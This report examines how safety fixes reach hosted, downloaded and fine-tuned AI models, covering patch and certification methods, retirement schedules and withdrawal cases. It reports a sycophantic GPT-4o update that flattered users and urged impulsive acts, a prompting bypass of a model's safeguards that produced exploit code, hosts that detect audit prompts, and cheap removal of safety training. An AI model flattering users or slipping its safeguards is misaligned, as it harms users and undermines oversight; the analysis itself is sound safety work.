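*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026), from Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, addresses the harder case of fine-tuned models that anyone can download. An organisation that downloads one often does not know how its maker trained it and lacks the resources to repeat the safety training. It can usually get the original "instruct" model, which the developer trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and the paper uses that model as its reference.

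1. **Find a direction.** They feed harmful and harmless prompts to the instruct model and record its internal state, a long list of numbers, for each prompt. They average the states for each group and subtract one average from the other. After scaling to length 1, the result is a direction, *v*, that roughly separates the two groups. On one graphics processor this takes a minute or two for a small model.
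2. **Build the add-on.** For selected blocks of weights *W*, they calculate a change, Δ*W* = λ*v*(*v*ᵀ*W*), in which λ sets the strength. In the instruct model itself, this makes the block's output along *v* stronger by the fraction λ and leaves the rest alone. With λ = 0.2, an output of 5 along *v* becomes 6, while an output of 3 at right angles to it stays at 3.
3. **Attach it.** The operator adds the stored change to any fine-tune of the same base. No training is necessary, and the operator can remove the add-on later.

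The researchers scored the models from 0 to 100 on resistance to harmful requests, resistance to cyber misuse, willingness to answer harmless questions, and general ability. Higher scores are better. The table gives the average of the four scores and the patch's effect on two of them.

| Base model and number of derivatives | Instruct model | Derivatives | With patch | Change in safety | Change in willingness to answer harmless questions |
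|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights (8) | 40.2 | 36.1 | 38.4 | +8.5 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion (4) | 51.0 | 43.3 | 46.1 | +3.5 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion (4) | 52.8 | 46.7 | 47.3 | +1.3 | −4.4 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion (4) | 54.4 | 50.8 | 50.5 | +5.6 | −7.6 |

On the smallest models, the patch recovered about 55% of the average loss and made the derivatives safer than the instruct model. It helped the larger models much less. At 27 billion weights, safety improved, but unnecessary refusals increased and general ability fell enough to lower the average slightly. Even among the eight small Llama models, patching lowered the average for three by 1.1 to 2.0 points.

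One of those eight is the raw Llama model from before instruction training, not a fine-tune. It scored 15.5 points below the instruct model. Excluding it lowers the average loss from 4.2 points to about 2.6, so ordinary fine-tuning did less damage in this group than the 4.2-point average suggests.

The scores are uncertain. Three AI models judged each answer, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. Han and Takahashi report that relying on a single judge could turn a measured gain in safety into a measured loss. They kept the test prompts separate from the prompts they had used to find the direction, but drew both from the same collections, so the patch might do less well on unfamiliar kinds of request.

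The researchers used only fixed prompts. They did not test optimised attacks, in which a program keeps rewording a request until it gets past a particular model's safeguards, or attacks by people who have the weights. The results therefore show how a patched model responds to ordinary misuse, not to a determined opponent. The researchers warn that somebody could adapt the add-on to weaken safeguards, and they plan to release the files in stages after a misuse review.

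RESTA did better in Han and Takahashi's tests than in those by Li and colleagues. On the small Llama models, it matched the new patch's average gain of 2.3 points, with a smaller improvement in safety and slightly fewer unnecessary refusals. Han and Takahashi used one moderate strength on public models with varied histories, while Li and colleagues raised the strength to repair models they had deliberately trained on harmful data. The near-perfect figures for TRACE also come from fine-tunes that its developers made. A test on public models would give a better idea of how widely one patch works.

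### Updates with a mathematical guarantee

All these methods require new tests after every update, because nobody knows in advance what the update will disturb. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, try to guarantee the outcome beforehand. They start with a score φ that measures bad performance, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and a limit δ on its average. If θ stands for the current weights and *M*(θ, *D*′) for the change that an update method makes after training on new data *D*′, the method is safe when

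average of φ(θ + *M*(θ, *D*′), *x*, *y*) ≤ δ, for every possible *D*′,

where the average runs over the questions *x* and correct answers *y* of the original task. The words "every possible" make this a strong promise. It has to hold even if someone chooses the new data in order to do damage.

To guarantee that an updated model stays within the limit, the researchers look for a region around the current weights in which every possible model does so. The simplest version gives each weight a lower and an upper bound. A standard technique then calculates the worst output that any combination of weights within those bounds could produce, using at most four times the computation needed to run the model once. After an update, the method resets any weight outside its bounds to the nearest bound. For example, if a weight may vary between 0.45 and 0.58 and training pushes it to 0.70, the method sets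 it to 0.58. The guarantee then holds whatever data or training method produced the update.

The guarantee has conditions. The starting model must already meet the limit, so the method cannot repair an existing flaw. It could only stop a repair from breaking something else. The score must also have a fixed minimum and maximum, and the test examples must be independent and representative of the task. Because any sample can mislead, the researchers subtract a safety margin from the limit. For a score between 0 and 1, *N* examples and a permitted failure probability β, the margin is

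√(ln(1/β) ÷ 2*N*).

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is about 3.9 percentage points, so a developer who wants to promise an error rate of at most 10% must show that the worst model in the region errs on no more than 6.1% of the sample. With 10,000 examples, the margin shrinks to 1.2 points and the limit rises to 8.8%.

A promise about a model's average behavior offers little protection against attackers, who look for the unusual prompts on which it fails. The model could stay within its limit on representative questions and still give dangerous answers to a few carefully worded ones.

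Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on small image classifiers and on two language tasks, detecting hate speech and judging a text's sentiment. In the language tests, existing language models converted each text into a list of numbers, and the researchers trained a single layer to classify the text from those numbers. They certified only that layer and left the language models' weights unchanged. After updates with new data, the classifiers kept a guaranteed minimum accuracy on the original task, though this sometimes made them slightly less accurate on the new one.

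Nobody has yet used the method to guarantee that a chat model will keep refusing harmful requests. The calculated bounds become looser as a network gets deeper, and the early layers may end up with almost no room to change. The researchers suggest that a developer could one day publish a safe region and require anyone who fine-tunes the model to stay inside it. Someone with a downloaded copy could ignore that requirement, but anyone could easily detect a breach in a published fine-tune by comparing its weights with the permitted bounds, without seeing the training data.

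## Do hosted models escape the problem?

Hosted models avoid many of the delivery and installation failures that left IoT devices unpatched, because the provider makes each change on its own servers. In the earlier example of 1,000 devices, 468 missed a fix that already existed. If everyone used the same version of a hosted model, that number could fall to zero.

The provider of a hosted model still has to notice a flaw and decide to correct it. Many providers also run several versions at once, some on other companies' servers.

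### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model too agreeable, so that it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's answers and adjust its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model handled memory and recent data. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes these changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

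OpenAI's standard test results looked good, and the few users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and paying users later on 29 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company reversed the change within five days of starting to release it.

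The same update channel had spread the fault to those users in two days. OpenAI had not announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle. The repair was quick partly because a better version already existed. If every earlier version had shared the fault, OpenAI would have had to train a new one, perhaps relying on a filter or system prompt in the meantime.

No rule set the five-day pace. OpenAI later made voluntary commitments to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release and to announce even subtle updates.

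### The US order against two Claude models

In June 2026, a government cut off access to AI models by using their provider's control over them. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of this, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from both models (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on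 12 June and covered foreign nationals anywhere, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the repair, a newly trained classifier that screens requests and blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government let some US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, which the Commerce Secretary confirmed (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Fable returned to general use on 1 July.

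Anthropic considered the withdrawal unjustified. It said that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that a narrow bypass should not force a company to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the government gave no details of its concern in its letter, so outsiders cannot easily judge who was right.

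The order still shows how much a regulator can achieve when one company controls access. Anthropic cut off the models within hours, but no order could cut off access to weights that people had already downloaded. An export control is also a crude way to get a flaw fixed. The order set no standard for the repair, and Americans lost access too, although it did not bar them from using the models.

Anthropic has since proposed something closer to an update policy. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a way to score techniques for bypassing safeguards. The score would depend on how much capability the technique unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. For the most severe techniques, such as one already causing devastating damage to power grids, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it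 confirms the severity. It gives no deadline for less severe cases.

### Customers who keep an old version

A business that builds a product on a hosted model often wants the model to stay the same, because even a small change in answer formatting can break the product. Providers therefore offer dated versions that customers can keep using after newer ones appear, a practice called version pinning. OpenAI's dated versions of GPT-4o came from May, August and November 2024. A business that had pinned one of them never received the sycophantic update of April 2025, but it would have missed a safety improvement too.

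Microsoft sells access to many models through its Foundry service. It does not change a model's weights once the model is generally available, and its security patches to the surrounding software do not affect the model's outputs. A flaw in the weights can therefore last as long as that version does. The provider can put a better filter in front of the old version, as Anthropic did with Fable, but this may not stop every harmful answer.

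Providers eventually retire old versions, so customers cannot pin them forever. OpenAI, Anthropic (*Model deprecations*) and AWS (*Model lifecycle*, which covers Bedrock) publish retirement schedules. The terms for Microsoft and Google Cloud date from May 2026, and the Bedrock terms apply to models launched on the service since 7 September 2026.

| Service | Notice or lifetime | Exception for security or safety | At retirement |
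|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months' notice for general models and 3 for specialised ones; sometimes only 2 weeks for previews | Shorter notice if safety or compliance requires it | Requests fail, though some developers may be able to buy continued access |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days' notice | None stated | Requests fail |
| Microsoft Foundry | 18 months from launch, with a reminder at least 60 days before the end | Emergency retirement with shorter notice | Standard deployments move to a newer model unless the customer refuses, in which case they stop working |
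| Amazon Bedrock | 6 months' or 45 days' notice | No general exception stated; GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's terms | Requests fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the model's provider |
| Google Cloud | Date announced after the next stable version appears | None stated | Requests typically fail |

OpenAI and Microsoft explicitly distinguish security problems from ordinary upgrades, but for security problems they only reserve the right to withdraw a model sooner. None of the five schedules commits the company to repair a flaw, or to remove a version that has one, by a certain date.

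These schedules also differ from a device's support period because they specify how long a version will remain available, not how long the provider will keep fixing it. Anthropic's "legacy" models, for instance, remain available but no longer receive updates.

A shorter notice period removes old flaws sooner but gives customers less time to test a replacement. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice, three times the present minimum. Anthropic will retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days after telling developers.

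### Copies on other companies' servers

The same model often runs on several companies' clouds, so it may still be available after one of them withdraws it. Microsoft retired the August 2024 version of GPT-4o from its standard service on 31 March 2026 and moved customers to GPT-5.1, but OpenAI plans to serve that version until 14 January 2027. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Anthropic's models on Bedrock, and Google does the same for the copies it manages.

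Even one company's services can differ on when a model will be shut down. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer asked Google why one of its services listed no shutdown date for the model while another listed 20 October 2026.

The June order exposed the same division. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that access returned on 1 July on the platforms Anthropic controlled. Anthropic said it would restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible", without giving a date. This delayed the return of a repaired model, which is much less dangerous than delaying the withdrawal of a faulty one. But an update policy would have to bind every host in both cases, and Amazon's private arrangements could leave copies running after the public retirement date.

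### Fine-tunes of hosted models

A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model has to rebuild the fine-tune when the provider retires the base model. At OpenAI, fine-tunes stop working on the same day as their base model. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) reports that the October 2026 shutdown included fine-tuned versions.

Customers cannot always rebuild on the suggested replacement. In April 2026, OpenAI recommended GPT-5 nano to customers with fine-tunes of GPT-4.1 nano, but did not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5 nano, according to *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), a reply on the company's developer forum. OpenAI has since scheduled GPT-5 nano's retirement for 11 December, seven weeks after those fine-tunes were due to stop working. The Google customer who asked about Flash-Lite had a similar problem, because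 Google's documentation said newer fine-tunes could not process requests in batches, which the old one could.

OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. From 6 January 2027, remaining customers will not be able to start new training, although their existing fine-tunes will run until OpenAI retires the base models. A customer who discovers a flaw after 6 January may still be able to run the model but will not be able to retrain it through the service.

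Microsoft gives customers more time. It plans to let them run fine-tunes of the August 2024 GPT-4o until October 2027, 18 months after it retired the base version from its standard service. Customers avoid a hurried rebuild, but any flaw their fine-tunes inherited stays in use longer. Providers could instead add a safety patch to every fine-tune they host, as Li and colleagues did in their tests, but none commits to this in the five schedules.

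### Users who resist a replacement

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026 and did not bring it back.

The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). BlueBeba, a long-standing supporter, had just proposed that OpenAI release the retired model's weights, without its training data or methods. He argued that a company could hardly call a model obsolete enough to retire yet too valuable ever to release. He also thought its ability to follow jokes and tone in live conversation mattered more than test scores.

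Some of what supporters like about a model could be what a safety update is meant to reduce, though they may also have good reasons to prefer a model that suits them. VentureBeat reported one critic's view that the campaign was itself evidence of a problem, because the model had come to cater to people's preferences so well that they resisted its retirement. OpenAI's experience in April 2025 gives this view some support, because early users had liked the sycophantic version.

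The device owners in the earlier sections who declined an update kept the old firmware. ChatGPT users cannot keep a model that OpenAI withdraws, so they have to persuade the company to bring it back. If OpenAI released the weights, it would satisfy BlueBeba's request but permanently lose the ability to patch the released copies.

### Models on phones, browsers and PCs

Gemini Nano on Android phones, Phi Silica on Windows PCs, and the small AI model built into Google's Chrome browser all run on the user's device but receive updates from their vendors.

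These models fall between hosted and downloaded ones. The vendor controls the update channel, but every device has its own copy, so some of the problems seen with IoT devices recur. A phone may be switched off or short of storage when a new version comes out. The vendor can stop every copy within hours, as Anthropic did, only if each device is online and designed to carry out a stop command.

App developers may have to rebuild their own additions too. Apple lets them train adapters, small sets of add-on weights, for the language model built into its devices. According to Apple's 2025 developer documentation, each adapter works with only one version of that model, so developers must train a new one for every new version. An owner who updates the phone can receive Apple's improved model before the app's developer has a working adapter for it. At OpenAI, by contrast, a customer's fine-tune keeps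 running on the old base model until OpenAI retires that model. Apple's arrangement removes an old flaw sooner, but it makes more work for developers and may leave users with a broken feature.

### How outsiders can check which model a host runs

Customers usually see only a model's answers, so they have to trust the host about which version produced them. To save money, a host might quietly run a smaller model or a "quantized" one, with weights stored at lower precision. It could also falsely claim to have installed a fix.

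If the model's weights are public, a tester can compare the service with a genuine copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a rank-based method. Suppose a tester sends a prompt to the service once and to the genuine copy 99 times, scores each of the 100 answers numerically, and notes where the service's answer ranks. If both run the same model, every rank from 1 to 100 is equally likely. Over many prompts, about a tenth of the service's answers should fall in the lowest ten ranks. If half of them do, the service is probably running something else.

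The prompts for such a test can look like ordinary use. This matters because a dishonest host that recognised the test prompts could send them to the genuine model and everyone else's prompts to the cheaper one.

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin used a related method to test 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Answers from 11 of the services differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. This shows that a familiar model name does not guarantee identical behaviour, but it does not mean that the 11 hosts were cheating, since quantization or a different software setting could also explain the differences.

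Hosts can make a substituted model harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examined hosts that randomly mix two models' answers, recognise standard test questions, or disclose less information. Tests that used only the text of the answers were poor at detecting subtle substitutions. The probabilities a model assigns to each word gave stronger evidence, but many hosts don't reveal them.

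None of these comparisons works directly on GPT or Claude, because outsiders have no genuine copy to compare with. A customer could send the same prompts every week and look for a shift in the answers, but couldn't tell from a shift whether the provider had fixed a particular flaw. Testing for the flaw itself is more useful, preferably with the provider's cooperation. According to Anthropic, researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable after the June order.

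### The price of central control

A provider that can change a model for everyone can also break customers' products. Google sometimes sends requests for a retired model to a newer one automatically. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and by 8 October was routing requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A customer who had chosen the older model by name would get answers from the newer one without changing anything.

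Customers may also have little time to prepare. On 18 September, Google said it would serve its Gemini 2.5 models until further notice. On 2 November, it announced that it would send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. The newer model did not accept some old settings, so a customer's software could fail even though Google had supplied a replacement.

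Google did not present these changes as security fixes, but the same method could move customers, including those who ignore emails, off a dangerous version in days. Customers would probably accept this more readily if the provider used it only for serious flaws, described the change, and let them test the replacement first when the danger allowed time for it.

Dependence on one company is harder to reduce. Customers lost Fable 5 on 12 June without notice, and Anthropic could not promise when access would return. Anthropic's other models remained available, so a business that had already tested one of them could switch that evening. A business with its own copy of an open-weight model would have had no interruption, but it would have had to find and install its own fixes.

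## Do fixes reach downloaded models and their fine-tunes?

A company that hosts a closed model can roll out a fix to all its users, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt one. Bengio and colleagues make this comparison in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and add that businesses inherit a model's flaws when they build it into their own systems. The comparison holds because developers do not control downloaded copies. However, the report does not show how large the problem is, since it gives no figure for how many holders of a flawed model replace it.

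Such a figure is hard to obtain because a model's weights are only a file of numbers, and the developer isn't notified when someone copies the file, keeps using it or deletes it. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and the internet, noted in 2024 that developers who release weights can no longer see what users do with them.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many users have replaced a flawed model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that in July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. New models can therefore spread quickly, but people who download one may leave the old one running. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 companies use version 1 of a model. When a corrected version 2 comes out,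 300 of them switch to it, and 700 companies that never used version 1 also download it. The site records 1,000 downloads of version 2, but 70% of the original users still have the flaw.

### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a 2022 model that generates images from text. The company Runway created it, and Stability AI paid for the computing power. Its training data came from LAION-5B, a public index of more than five billion captioned online images.

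In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that the index included hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse (Stanford Internet Observatory, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*). They wrote, as quoted in 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned*, that the images did not necessarily have a drastic influence on a model's output, because a model can combine what it has learned about sexual activity with what it has learned about children. They thought the images probably had some influence, and worried that repeated copies of one image could reinforce the likeness of a particular victim. Retraining without the illegal images would therefore have fixed only part of the problem.

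David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, told Fortune (2023) that legitimate platforms could stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion for download, especially those that had no safeguards against abusive images and were often used to make them. The organisation behind LAION-5B took the index offline at once. Eight months later, it published a version with more than 2,000 links to suspected abuse images removed.

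The model stayed online throughout those eight months. A data scientist quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had more than 6 million downloads from Hugging Face in one month, more than any other image generator on the site. In the same article, a Hugging Face spokesperson, asked why the company still hosted the model, did not answer directly but said it encouraged people to use Safe Stable Diffusion, a variant that suppresses inappropriate images.

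The original Stable Diffusion 1.5 repository disappeared from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024. Hugging Face said it had not removed the model. Runway removed it, calling this a "planned deprecation" of models and code it no longer actively maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. A device maker that recalls a product normally tells owners what is wrong with it, but someone who already had Stable Diffusion 1.5 would have learned from Runway's explanation only that the model was no longer maintained.

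Other copies were available immediately. The file history of Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* (2024) shows that one user duplicated the model on the day of the removal, from a copy that a second user already had online. Comfy Org's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* offers the full weights in a 4.27-gigabyte file, which takes about six minutes to download over a 100-megabit connection. Its stated purpose is to preserve the model for uses such as testing older systems. In August 2026, two years after the removal, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* was still online at another mirror, with instructions for downloading and running the model, and ComfyUI Wiki's *Stable Diffusion 1.5* listed the weights for users of a popular image generation program.

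After the removal, programs could no longer download the model from Runway's address. On a dependent model's discussion page, in the thread *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 taken down*, the user muhammad-mujtaba-ai advised others to "Use other instead of this." This notice reached people who used a derivative, but it came from a fellow user and did not mention a safer model.

Runway's decision may have reduced the number of new users. GitHub, a site for sharing software, told NTIA that publicly posted material is obscure by default and becomes widely available only when people can find it easily. The copies' download counts are too incomplete to show whether this happened, since one re-upload had 3 downloads in a month but other pages show no count. This evidence also doesn't show how many of the people behind the earlier 6 million monthly downloads stopped using the model.

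The evidence on whether users will move to a safer version is somewhat better. Stability AI removed nude and sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in late 2022. The company's founder said the aim was to protect children, since an open model could not safely learn from both sexual images and images of children. Some users criticised the change, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Nearly two years later, version 1.5 was still the most downloaded image generator on Hugging Face.

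Version 2.0, a free successor with more carefully chosen training data, was available for most of version 1.5's life but clearly did not displace it. The comparison is an imperfect test of adoption because version 2.0 differed in other ways, many add-ons worked only with version 1.5, and programs that download the same file repeatedly inflate the download count.

### Derivatives and their missing records

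Correcting a base model does not change its existing fine-tunes, so anyone who wants to warn the makers of those fine-tunes must first find them. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) write that public repositories host millions of models and that a substantial share descend from a fairly small number of base releases. They do not give a percentage for that share, and they did not measure how often makers revise their derivatives. They argue that each round of copying and modification makes it harder to know where a model came from and who is responsible for it.

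Hugging Face's *diffusiondb sd15 lora* describes add-on weights for Stable Diffusion 1.5, trained on about 13,600 images. Its maker left images and prompts that scored high for sexual content out of the training data, but the add-on still runs on the old base model, with everything that model had learned. The page names Runway's deleted repository as the base, so a reader who checks there for a warning will find nothing.

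A record can also name the wrong parent. The page for one re-upload, Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, lists version 1.4 as the base model, but according to the model card, Runway's version 1.5 continued from version 1.2. A search for listed descendants of version 1.5 would miss this copy, even though its title includes the full name. These two pages do not show how common such errors are.

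A file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, is a more reliable way to recognise exact copies. Two identical files have the same hash, and changing a single weight produces a different one. Comfy Org says its main file has the same hash as Runway's original. It also offers a 2.13-gigabyte version that stores each weight in two bytes instead of four. That version has a different hash, but it behaves almost identically and has the same flaw. Hugging Face also hosts a version converted for a different software library, and the person who converted it checked that its numbers matched the source. A search for the original's hash would miss both versions and every fine-tune.

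Each derivative adds a step at which a fix can fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 products contain a flawed base model, 400 directly and 600 through a fine-tune. The developer publishes a corrected base model. Half of all operators install any fix they are offered, and 30% of fine-tune makers rebuild their models on it.

| Route | Products | Offered a fix | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
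| Base model used directly | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| Base model used through a fine-tune | 600 | 180 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 580 | 290 |

In the end, 29% of the products are protected. If every operator installed every available fix, the share would rise to 58%, and the remaining 420 products would stay unprotected until the makers of their fine-tunes released fixes.

### American companies that use Chinese models

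Some large companies have described how they use downloaded models and how quickly they could replace them. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published an investigation of American businesses that use Chinese open-weight models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the home-rental company Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One assists guests and hosts in about 80,000 exchanges a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

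Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. The developers therefore have no customer records they could use to send a security notice, and the companies have no contract that entitles them to a fix. Any notice would have to reach the companies through public channels.

Their customers may know even less. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public found out only when an independent developer identified the base model. Until then, a Cursor customer who read about a flaw in Moonshot's model would have had no reason to think it affected them. The chairmen proposed an "AI bill of materials" to help buyers identify the models inside a product.

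Accounts differ on how long it would take to remove such models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports a warning that once the models take root, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee's report (2026), the chairmen use similar words about earlier foreign technology, such as Huawei's network equipment. Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The chairmen write that tracing an AI model's derivatives is far harder than locating equipment, and that replacing the derivatives "can take months of work".

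DoorDash's estimates also suggest that replacing a model in a single product would take months. The company said it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could switch away from most of its other Chinese models almost immediately. DoorDash can change a model from its offices, whereas a phone company has to send a technician to replace a radio on a mast. Replacing models across the whole economy might still take years, since many businesses do not know which models their suppliers use and would have to find out first.

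These estimates are for switching suppliers. A company installing a corrected version of the same model might need less time, because the new version would probably work with its existing software. If it had fine-tuned the old version, as Airbnb had, it would still have to repeat the fine-tuning and test the result. The corrected version might also not be available on the same terms. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company that could keep using the flawed version for free might therefore have to negotiate for the fixed one, or be unable to get it.

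The investigation focused on where the models came from, how their developers trained them and whether American alternatives were good enough, according to the House Select Committee on China's press release, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). It did not measure how businesses handle updates. The chairmen, who want the government to support American alternatives, examined three companies, all with skilled engineers. A small business that downloaded a model once, or hired a contractor to install it, could take much longer than these companies to replace it.

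### How the steps compare with devices

A fix for a downloaded model has to go through the same five steps as a fix for a camera or router. The early steps are often easier for models, and the later ones harder.

| Step | Connected device | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Outsiders often have to work without the source code | Anyone can test the weights directly |
| Make the fix | Usually only the vendor has the code and the signing key | The developer, the fine-tune's maker or an outsider can change the weights |
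| Deliver it | Many devices can check for updates | The weights contain no update check |
| Install it | The owner agrees, or the device installs it automatically | The operator replaces the file, and makers of fine-tunes rebuild and retest |
| Verify it | The device can report its firmware version | The operator can check the file, but outsiders usually see only the model's answers |

The software that runs a model can partly supply the missing delivery step. Some programs load weights from a named repository on a site such as Hugging Face. If the developer put a corrected file at the same address, a program that checked for changes would download it the next time it started. This gives the repository's owner a limited update channel, but operators can close it by working offline or specifying a fixed version. They have good reason to, since the owner could also use the channel to change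 how their product behaves without warning. Runway used its control of the address to withdraw a model, but users could get around that by entering a different address.

No developer has a complete list of the copies, either. A device maker at least knows how many units it sold, and many of them may connect to its update servers. Some open-weight releases do not go through a central site. NTIA cites Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another. Nobody in such a network can recall the file or contact everyone who has it.

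A model's size makes some difference here. NTIA observes that very large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where authorities can send a legal request to the company that owns the machines. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a hard case because it is small enough to run on a home computer. A model that needs a rack of expensive processors has fewer operators, and authorities could find a larger share of them.

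Websites that host models can limit further copying, but they have done so unevenly. After Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5, the image-model site Civitai kept offering it and hundreds of derivatives, and told IEEE Spectrum that it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. In July 2025, journalists sent Hugging Face links to models that people could use to make sexual deepfakes of real women, and the company removed only some of the models, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

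### Users who do not want the fix

Camera owners may neglect an update, but hardly any want a camera that strangers can break into. However, someone may choose an AI model because of its supposed flaw. A person who wants abusive images or help with an attack will prefer a version that refuses less, and the harm falls mainly on other people.

The House Homeland Security Committee describes breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions within days of each other in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source security-testing tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If DeepSeek released a version that refused such work, this attacker would have no reason to install it.

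Even someone who has only the safer version may be able to undo the fix. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for less than $200 of computing. The House chairmen put the cost at a few thousand dollars for a recent model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. These sums would deter a casual user, but not a criminal group planning to rob a bank. Toh and Jain conclude that developers should not offer the most capable models for download.

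A safer release can still do some good because most users are not attackers, and many, as Bengio and colleagues point out, lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards. If the developer and hosting sites offer the corrected version by default, most people who download the model afterwards will get it. The fix then protects new users better than existing ones, whereas a firmware update for a camera that is no longer on sale mainly protects existing owners.

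For the most dangerous abilities, developers can do more before release than after. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering harmful material out of the training data was ten times as effective as defences added after training at preventing misuse through fine-tuning, though filtering may also remove useful abilities. A copy that never had a dangerous ability does not need an update to remove it, and its holder would have to teach the model that ability from scratch.

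### Repairs by outsiders

Supporters of open weights reply that users do not have to wait for the vendor. Anyone can examine a released model, and anyone with the skill and hardware can repair it, even if the developer has lost interest or gone bankrupt. Bengio and colleagues agree that open release lets more people test and improve a model, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find its flaws.

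The Safety Direction Adapter, described earlier, is one such repair. Its Japanese developers needed only the downloadable weights to build it for derivatives of Meta's and Alibaba's models. An outsider could not have made the same repair to a closed model.

The LAION case shows that openness can also help with data. Stanford's researchers could search the index because it was public. Its owners then cleaned it with help from Stanford and from anti-abuse organisations in Canada and Britain. If a company had trained a model on a private collection containing the same images, outsiders might never have known.

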